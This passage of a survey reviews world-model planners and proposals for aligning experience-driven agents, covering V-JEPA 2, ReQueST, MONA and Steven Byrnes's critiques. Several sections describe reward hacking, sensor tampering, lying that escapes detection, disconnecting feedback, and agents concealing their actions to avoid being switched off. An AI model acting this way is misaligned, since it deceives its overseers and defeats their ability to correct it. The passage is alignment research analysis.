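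The Diplomacy agents whose search penalised departures from a cloned human policy used this kind of prior. In robotics, the prior mostly makes search more efficient. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict both the next latent state and a distribution of likely actions, and its planner evaluates actions sampled from that distribution. Compared with earlier planners of the same family, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks. Better candidate actions may not explain the whole gain, because learning to predict actions also changes what the latent states represent. Any competent source of actions could also make search more efficient, even if a person would not act that way.

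### Planning towards a picture

A goal image avoids the need for a reward model, although the encoder still determines which outcomes count as similar to the goal. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 78% for an earlier planner whose networks also learned together from images and 92% for one built on a large pretrained image encoder. The tests were fairly easy because Maes and colleagues took each starting point and goal from the same recorded episode, 25 time steps apart, so the goal was always within reach and looked like the training data. They acknowledge that planning only works over short horizons.

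With the same trained model, the cross-entropy method scored 96%, while three methods that improve a single plan by following the gradient of the planning objective scored between 26% and 84%. A plan may therefore fail because of the search rather than the world model. In the simplest task, walking from one room to another through a door, LeWorldModel did worse than both other planners, even though its latent states recorded the agent's position just as accurately.

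Latent states can also leave out part of the goal. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent state. The best estimates of the cube's position had a correlation of 0.999 with the true values, but the best estimates of its orientation had a correlation of only 0.16. A planner that measures distance between such states will give almost no weight to the cube's final orientation.

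*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a larger planner that works on real robot arms. Its developers pretrained an encoder on a large video collection, froze it, and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or its success. The planner then worked on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the data. At each step it looked one action ahead, evaluating 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds, and the arm carried out the chosen action before the planner ran again.

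The table compares it with Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories. The V-JEPA team further trained Octo to imitate the operators in the full version of the same dataset. Each figure covers 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) | Octo (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
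| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner used recordings of human operators to learn what actions do, but it chose actions without regard to how often the operators had chosen them. On these tasks, this worked better than imitating the operators. The figures are rough, though. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing the box requires grasping it first.

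In one reaching test, a 10 cm move would have taken the arm to its goal, but the planner's cost function was lowest for a move of about 5 cm. The arm still ended up within 4 cm of the goal because the planner ran again after each move. The developers also limited each action to about 13 cm, a crude way to keep the search where the world model is reliable, since larger actions were rare in the training data.

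Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action. A planner built on Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes per action while considering a tenth as many candidates, and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position, and its developers tried several positions by hand before choosing one. For pick-and-place tasks, they had to supply a picture of the final goal and pictures of two intermediate stages, first with the object in the gripper and then with it near its destination.

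A goal picture also leaves out most of what people care about in how the robot reaches the goal. Unless the developers add a separate guardrail, a plan that swings the arm past someone's face scores no worse than one that avoids it, as long as both end in the same place.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

In the Atari experiments, people judged what the agent had already done. With a world model, they can judge what it might do. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It generates four kinds of imagined trajectory for a person to label:

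- trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most;
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which may expose reward hacking;
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger;
- trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled.

The person marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. To keep the trajectories realistic, ReQueST maximises

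J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

where J measures how well a trajectory τ serves one of the four purposes, p(τ) is its probability under the world model, and λ here sets the weight on realism. If λ is too low, people may not be able to make sense of what they see. If it is too high, they see only ordinary behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and was then tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on feedback about real behaviour never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed the task to produce this contrast, which required λ = 0. In a car-racing game, the most realistic queries worked best.

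The world model in these experiments learned from random exploration, which could be dangerous outside a simulator. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human exploration instead. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in a simulated arena with three apples. They were told to explore while avoiding hazards, which in one version meant the arena's unprotected edge.

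People then watched imagined clips and drew a curve for each, rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. Drawing 700 curves took ten hours. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. For the other 200, the researchers optimised the actions to get the highest or lowest predicted reward. The reward model learned from the world model's predicted images, the same kind of images it scores during planning.

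To act, the agent imagined 128 random plans of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and planned again. (By the earlier arithmetic, the best-looking of 128 equally good plans is overrated by about 2.6 standard deviations.)

| Agent in the arena with an open edge | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning |
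| Standard reinforcement learning on the true reward | 3 | More than 900 falls during training, even in the best case |
| Random actions | 1 | Fell in about half of test episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were the contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the episodes with falls and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two movable blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent didn't use this reward and was the only one that could do the task.

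The learned reward was not enough on its own, however, because the curves gave more credit the closer the agent was to an apple. The best plan would have been to walk up to one and stand there, so Rahtz and colleagues had to add a hand-written bonus of 100 points for when a nearby apple suddenly disappeared. When people used the simpler good, unsafe and neutral labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had very few examples of success, as with a random agent in Atari.

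Ideally, developers would run the finished agent inside the world model and check that it was safe before letting it act. Rahtz and colleagues say that theirs wasn't good enough for this, because its predictions didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or closely match the real arena. If the blocks were out of sight in the first frame, the world model generated some in arbitrary places. People must also be able to recognise danger, preferably before it is too late, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gives little warning before the cup drops.

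### Learning both models from scratch

ReQueST's world model came from people's exploration. In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues dispense with that too. The agent starts without recordings or pretrained networks and learns its reward, its world model and an estimate of long-term value together. It has an ensemble for each. At every predicted step, its planner adds up

mean reward + λ_r × reward uncertainty + λ_d × prediction uncertainty

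and at the end of the plan it adds the estimated value of what follows, with a bonus for uncertainty about that as well. The agent therefore prefers plans that look good or that would teach it something. Labellers compare stretches of its real behaviour, so unlike ReQueST's agent it has to try something before anyone can object. Once the labels run out, a trained policy takes over from the planner.

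Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with labels computed from the true reward and label budgets typical of earlier work. Its success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76.1%. The same planner without the uncertainty bonuses or the matching rule for choosing comparisons averaged 62.6%, and two methods without a world model averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. Because these averages include the early, unsuccessful part of training, they favour methods that learn quickly and are a weaker measure of how well the finished agent performs. UBP2 did badly on two tasks, with 29.9% at hammering a nail and 36.4% at sweeping an object into a hole.

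Uncertainty about the world model mattered much more than uncertainty about the reward. Removing the prediction bonus lowered the average to 69.8%, while removing the reward bonus lowered it only to 75.5%. Removing the rule for choosing comparisons, which favours pairs with high and uncertain predicted reward, lowered the average to 69.3%. These tests used five runs per task, and some reduced versions beat the full one on individual tasks.

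Nabail and colleagues also prove, under strong assumptions, that the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The uncertainty estimates must be well calibrated, the planner must find the best plan every time, and errors in the value estimates must not build up too quickly. Neural ensembles and sampling planners don't guarantee any of these conditions.

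### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent that can't safely try things out needs to avoid uncertainty instead of seeking it. MOPO and MOReL are methods for learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the agent can't discover that its world model is wrong. MOPO, as Nabail and colleagues describe it, lowers the reward of each imagined step in proportion to the uncertainty of the prediction. MOReL ends the imagined episode with a large negative reward if its world models' disagreement about a step exceeds a threshold.

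Suppose a cautious plan has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while a bold one has a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 4. With a penalty of twice the uncertainty, the cautious plan scores 7 and the bold plan scores 4, so the agent picks the cautious one. With a bonus equal to the uncertainty, as in UBP2, the scores are 8.5 and 16, so it picks the bold one. If the bold plan really is worth 12, the penalized agent loses 4 points every time and never learns the plan's true value, because it never tries it. Pessimistic reward models have the same drawback for an agent trained from scratch.

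Penalizing uncertainty also works only when some plans are more uncertain than others. If a thousand plans are equally uncertain, the penalty lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the planner still picks the most overrated plan.

MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty about what will happen, not whether anyone would want it to happen. If a robot can confidently predict that a vase will break when pushed off a shelf, neither method would penalise it for pushing the vase. A KL penalty towards a model of human behaviour would, because people rarely push vases off shelves.

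## Proposals for aligning experience-driven and objective-driven agents

An agent that doesn't imitate people needs some other reason not to push vases off shelves. Someone has to supply that reason through the reward, the planner's cost function or approval of the agent's actions. Researchers have tested few of these proposals, and only on small tasks.

### A reward network that users can adjust

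Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, think people usually give feedback too early. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant can't discover a better strategy that the expert undervalues. Commentators undervalued AlphaGo's move 37 in the same way. Silver and Sutton would rather reward agents for the measured consequences of their actions, which they call grounded signals. These might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", or exam results for "help me learn Spanish". People can supply some of the measurements themselves, such as whether a cake tasted good or how much a headache hurts.

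A neural network would turn these signals into a reward. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and give out a single number. Users would say how satisfied they were, and training would adjust the network accordingly. In the simplest version, the network only chooses a weight w for each signal s, and there are two levels of optimization:

inner level: find the policy π_w that maximises the expected total of Σ wᵢ sᵢ

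outer level: choose the weights w that maximise users' satisfaction with π_w

A few complaints from a user can redirect an agent that learns from millions of measurements. Suppose a fitness agent's reward is 0.5 times daily steps, in thousands, plus 0.5 times hours of sleep. A routine of 20,000 steps and five hours' sleep scores 12.5, while 10,000 steps and eight hours' sleep scores 9, so the agent recommends the first. The user complains of exhaustion, and the outer level changes the weights to 0.1 for steps and 0.9 for sleep. The first routine now scores 6.5 and the second 8.2, so the agent recommends the second.

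In this scheme, human wishes influence the agent through the request, the choice of signals and the feedback. Nothing in it keeps the agent's behaviour close to human behaviour. The reward network could still introduce a human prior, because it has to connect the word "fitness" with heart rate. Silver and Sutton don't say how it would learn this, and a pretrained language model would be an obvious source. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that is one of their main examples of learning from experience, also began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

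They report no experiment with the reward network. They expect it to help with safety because an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour, and because users could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. They admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, that such agents may be harder to interpret, and that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. Silver wrote this at Google DeepMind, before he founded Ineffable Intelligence, so the proposal isn't necessarily Ineffable's safety plan.

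### Guardrail costs in a planner

LeCun wants AI systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he argues briefly that language models can't be. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, the probability of a correct answer is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes breaks the second assumption.

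His alternative goes back to 2022. LeCun (2022) divides an agent's cost into an intrinsic part, which training can't change, and a trainable part, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded rule. The later lectures add guardrails. The planner looks for actions that minimise

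C(s_T) + Σ G(s_t)

where the s_t are the states that the world model predicts. The task cost C applies to the final state, and the guardrail cost G applies to every state on the way. Unlike a goal picture, guardrails can therefore affect how the robot gets there. A change to a guardrail also takes effect the next time the agent plans, without retraining a policy.

In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) keeps this design and applies it at several levels. For example, a high-level plan to travel from New York to Paris sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower-level plan deals with finding a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except for adjusting the world model or the trainable cost when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

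The robot arm can reach straight past someone's hand at a cost of 1 or go around it at a cost of 3. Suppose the guardrail adds 10 times the predicted probability of hitting the hand. If the world model predicts a 30% chance, the straight path costs 4 and the arm goes around. If it wrongly predicts 5%, the straight path costs 1.5 and the arm takes it. Even with the right prediction, the arm goes straight if an obstacle raises the cost of going around to 6. Raising the guardrail's weight to 100 would prevent that, but the arm would still depend on the world model to predict the danger.

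Keeping a guardrail fixed is also hard, because its input is a latent state that the agent has learned. If the encoder keeps learning, a number that used to track the distance to a hand may come to represent something else. Freezing the encoder avoids this, but then the agent can't learn to represent new hazards. The latent state may also leave out information the guardrail needs. In the planner of Maes and colleagues, it recorded hardly anything about a cube's orientation. With a latent state like that, a guardrail against tipping a full cup would have little information about the cup's tilt.

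Under this proposal, people specify what they want by writing the task cost and the guardrails. That may be manageable for a guardrail like "keep 20 cm away from hands". But nobody has a formula for "don't humiliate the patient", so developers would have to train that guardrail on human judgements, and it would have the same weaknesses as any other reward model.

LeCun's 2026 lecture presents planning results on reaching goals but no test of the guardrails. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties of the systems the company wants to build, and names healthcare and industrial process control among the areas where the company hopes to apply them. It doesn't explain how the guardrails would work.

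In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might deal with his objections.

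### What pretraining provides and experience doesn't

Byrnes makes a longer case against the other proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks their plan would make those agents callous.

Part of his argument concerns imitation. Pretraining turns observed human behaviour directly into a language model's own behaviour. When the model sees that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. An agent that watches people through a camera learns to predict sights and sounds, but it acts by sending commands to its motors, and nothing automatically converts its predictions into those commands.

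Byrnes gives the example of an observer who sees a man in a queue and learns that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes. This gives the observer a reason to join only if they already want ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward function. An artificial agent would have such a drive only if its developers found a way to build it in.

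He therefore treats a chatbot's kindness as some evidence that it isn't hiding hostility, because it probably inherited its manner from people. But an agent trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning may be kind because kindness earned reward. If cooperating serves that agent's purposes in 95% of situations, he sees no reason to expect it to cooperate in the other 5%.

OpenAI deliberately gave its Minecraft agent an imitation prior learned from videos of people. This narrows the objection somewhat, to agents without such a prior.

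A commenter on Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) thinks Byrnes gives pretraining too much credit even in language models. The commenter argues that pretraining only makes behaviours possible, and that alignment comes mostly from reinforcement learning selecting among them. The reweighting formula is consistent with both claims. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent that starts from random weights, because it has no considerate behaviour for reinforcement learning to select.

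### Gamed rewards and corrections that come too late

Byrnes also expects agents to game the reward. A fitness agent could force its user to exercise endlessly, attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could accumulate money all over the world in case it proves useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could force the user to express satisfaction.

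The outer level of optimization doesn't reassure him. He imagines a system that chooses weights for 100 signals, and points out that this flexibility doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. In the fitness example, suppose the paint shaker produces a count of 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for eight hours. With weights of 0.1 per thousand steps and 0.9 per hour of sleep, this earns 17.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the healthy routine. If the outer level removes the weight on steps, the highest-scoring policy is to sedate the user.

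A real network could use subtler rules, such as ignoring steps when the user's heart rate stays at its resting level. The agent would then earn more reward by finding a way around that rule. Byrnes invites readers to write down a reward function and says he will show how an agent could game it, but he doesn't prove that every reward network can be gamed.

A good reward function wouldn't be enough either, because an agent that plans far ahead has to choose before it receives the real reward. It uses a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they may disagree about an inventive plan, which is unfamiliar by definition. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug because their estimate, formed without taking it, is that it would be bad, even though they would find it rewarding. Some alcoholics take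 a medicine, disulfiram, to stop themselves from drinking, which he likens to editing their own reward function. An agent might also edit its reward function in ways its developers don't want.

An agent corrects most such errors through experience. Suppose a robot's value function gives 10 points to a short cut across a wet floor and 10 points to disconnecting the cable that carries people's feedback, and both are really worth −5. The robot slips on the floor once, gets the bad reward and lowers its estimate. If it disconnects the cable, no bad reward arrives to correct the estimate. Byrnes puts an agent editing its reward or copying itself to another computer in the same category. He adds that an agent can keep a wrong belief about situations it avoids, because it never collects the evidence against that belief.

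Developers normally deal with all these faults by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to avoid being switched off, for instance by concealing what it is doing. Agents might try this and fail at first, but he fears that developers would train those attempts away in the same way and think they had solved the problem.

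None of this comes from experiments on the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind, which doesn't exist. Reward hacking in Atari and simulated robotics supports the smaller parts of his argument. It is much less certain that these faults would together lead to deliberate deception in a powerful agent, and Byrnes's claim that one can be "all-but-certain" of it goes far beyond the evidence. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says that no one, including him, has found it.

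### Correcting agents while they are weak

In the comments on his 2025 post, Byrnes argues that a reasoning model can learn that flagrant lying is bad in the same way it can learn that reaching the right answer is good, because developers have feedback on both. He expects AI companies to use this approach to fix much of the dishonesty in their current models.

People can penalise only the lies they notice, so, as *We need a field of Reward Function Design* observes, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each lie and loses 5 if someone detects it. If p is the chance of detection, a lie is worth 1 − 5p points on average, so lying raises the agent's expected score whenever p is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers that threshold to 2%, which removes many lies but leaves the ones people are least likely to detect. A KL penalty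 towards an honest reference policy would discourage lying whether or not anyone noticed, but an agent without such a reference lacks that protection.

One commenter suggests Silver might answer that the problem is real and the preprint doesn't solve it, but developers can keep working on it before AI systems are capable of anything disastrous. On this view, alignment is a normal engineering problem. Byrnes replies that nobody knows whether alignment has a practical solution until someone finds it. Corrections made on a weak agent also might not hold for a strong one. The reward models of McKinney and colleagues often failed with new agents, which is discouraging, though the evidence comes from very small tasks.

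Another commenter suggests that gaming the reward might hold back capabilities, so developers would have to solve it to make progress. AlphaZero became superhuman at games in which it had no way to cheat. An automated researcher that writes convincing papers with false results is useless. Byrnes answers that a company could give people a reward button and tell them not to press it until they were sure. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they can wait until the money is in the bank. The agent would then be useful until it could seize the button.

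He doesn't think the button would work for research on alignment itself, because people have often found wrong arguments on the subject convincing. The commenter believes that checking a solution is generally much easier than finding one, and their discussion of the point ends there.

Another objection, from a commenter, is that an agent in training is too weak to force anyone to give good feedback, so it would never get a reward for doing so. It would more likely learn some odd substitute for what people want, which would differ from what they want in new situations. Byrnes compares this to saying that a chess program will learn to protect its queen and therefore never discover a queen sacrifice. He thinks an agent capable enough to do science or run a company would explore a wide range of strategies. If the commenter is right, though, the agent's behaviour in new situations would be unpredictable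 even if the reward function were carefully designed.

### Helping people to judge

All these exchanges depend on how well people can evaluate what an agent has done. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a general programme around this evaluation. Training agents on learned rewards makes sense if judging an outcome is easier than producing it, as it was for the backflip.

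Some tasks are also too hard to judge. Few people could tell whether a computer chip's design was good, for example. The programme's proposed method for such tasks is recursive reward modeling, in which developers first train helper agents on narrower questions, such as how much heat the chip would produce or whether it had security flaws. A person with these helpers then gives the feedback that trains the chip-designing agent. The helpers also learn from reward models, which are trained on questions that people can judge with less help.

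The method learns what people want from their judgements at every level, so it doesn't need a human-like reference policy. But mistakes can pass upwards. If each level is 95% reliable and no later level catches an earlier mistake, a chain of five levels is right 77% of the time. People might do better by noticing when two helpers disagree, or worse if all the helpers share a blind spot. A helper is also an agent with a learned reward, so it may learn to give reports that please its evaluators.

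The 2018 paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the recursion. The evidence for the basic method comes from work in Atari games and simulated robotics.

### Inferring a goal that the user already knows

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant must infer the goal from what the person does. It treats a score only as evidence about the goal, so it has no reason to raise a score it knows is a poor guide.

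Suppose someone in Minecraft is building either a hut or a tower, and the assistant assigns each a 50% probability. Adding a wall is worth 1 point if the goal is a hut and −3 if it is a tower. The expected value of building it is therefore −1, so the assistant waits. The person then places a block in a spot that a hut builder would choose 60% of the time and a tower builder 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hut rises to 86%. The wall is now worth 0.43 points on average, so the assistant starts to build.

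The assistant is cautious because it is uncertain about the goal, and its caution is only as good as its model of people. If beginners who want a tower also put a block there 60% of the time, the probability of a hut should have stayed at 50%, and an assistant that didn't know this about beginners would be too confident about the goal.

Solving such games exactly is infeasible when there are many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends AlphaZero-style search with a network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. Its developers tested it on building tasks in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant did better than ones trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation, and in a study with human participants it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building.

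This is the most direct evidence for any of these proposals, and it still relies on human data. The developers trained the assistant with simulated users, and their best simulation combined imitation of human players with planning through piKL, the method from Diplomacy. So the assistant's own policy doesn't need to imitate people, but its model of the user still needs a human prior. The test also provides little evidence about wishes that go beyond the building, such as leaving a neighbour's garden alone, because the reward covered only the structure.

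### Approving one step at a time

Google DeepMind's *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, 2025) is designed to prevent long-term schemes without anyone having to recognise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether it seems good. The overseer can consider the distant future, but the agent gets no reward for how that future actually turns out.

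Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning 5 points if the program passes. The overseer gives 1 point for thorough tests and 0.2 points for trivial ones. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always with trivial ones.

| First step | Approval | Expected later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
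| Trivial tests | 0.2 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Unlike ordinary training, which favours trivial tests, MONA favours thorough ones because they look better to the overseer. The overseer doesn't even have to suspect a plan to cheat.

MONA's developers tested it on two-step tasks with language models, one of them similar to this example, and on a longer task in a small grid world where an agent could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a multi-step hack each time, but MONA avoided it. The grid world result is the most relevant here because that agent had no pretrained model of human behaviour. MONA uses human foresight at each step in place of the human reference. An overseer can still be fooled within a single step, for example by tests that look thorough but aren't.

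MONA limits an agent's capability. An overseer who shared the commentators' opinion of move 37 would have withheld approval, and the agent would have had no later victory to learn from. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton hope for effective strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues at DeepMind designed MONA to avoid them. He agrees with both groups about the facts. He thinks that long-term goals are probably necessary for general intelligence, that MONA is therefore too limiting, and that this is bad news.

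### Research on reward functions

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The reward is a small piece of code, but it has a large influence on what the agent learns. Reversing its sign in an agent that learns the board game Othello would make the agent expert at losing instead of winning.

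*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) collects some ideas for such a field. One is to base rewards also on what the agent is thinking, which developers would have to read from its internal activity. A curiosity bonus is a simple example, because it depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and thinks they lead to agents that misbehave whenever nobody can tell.

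If such a reading were reliable, an agent could be penalised for lying itself, not only for getting caught. But as a commenter on Byrnes's earlier post points out, the agent might learn during training to think in a form that doesn't trigger the penalty. The discriminator that Tien and colleagues used to keep their robots near familiar data failed in much the same way.

A second idea is to limit how closely the agent's motivations fit the reward. An agent that fits it too well will exploit errors in the reward, so developers could stop updating the motivations at some point. This resembles early stopping in RLHF, except that early stopping keeps a language model near a pretrained model, while an agent trained from scratch stays near whatever it had learned by then. Byrnes thinks stopping everything at once would be too crude, and stopping selectively also causes problems, because the agent's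 motivations then have to cover ideas it hadn't encountered when they were fixed.

The agent could also care about how things happen, not only how they end. "Humans will end up in control" permits a plan that takes control away and returns it a century later, whereas "humans remain in control" rules that plan out. Byrnes suggests scoring each plan partly on how well it matches the second description. A planner could use this score as a guardrail, if anyone could train a network to recognise reliably whether humans remain in control in predicted states.

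Byrnes's main source of hope is the human brain, which he regards as a reinforcement learning system whose reward function leads, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. He thinks people get some reward merely from imagining the approval of those they admire, even when nobody is watching. If researchers understood how this works, they might give an agent something like a human reward instead of a human policy. Byrnes has published hypotheses about the brain circuits involved, and says they need much more experimental data. Another commenter on his 2025 post doesn't expect reward alone to be enough, arguing that people care about the world largely because evolution and culture did most of the learning for them, and that an agent would have to get such concern from its built-in design or by imitation.
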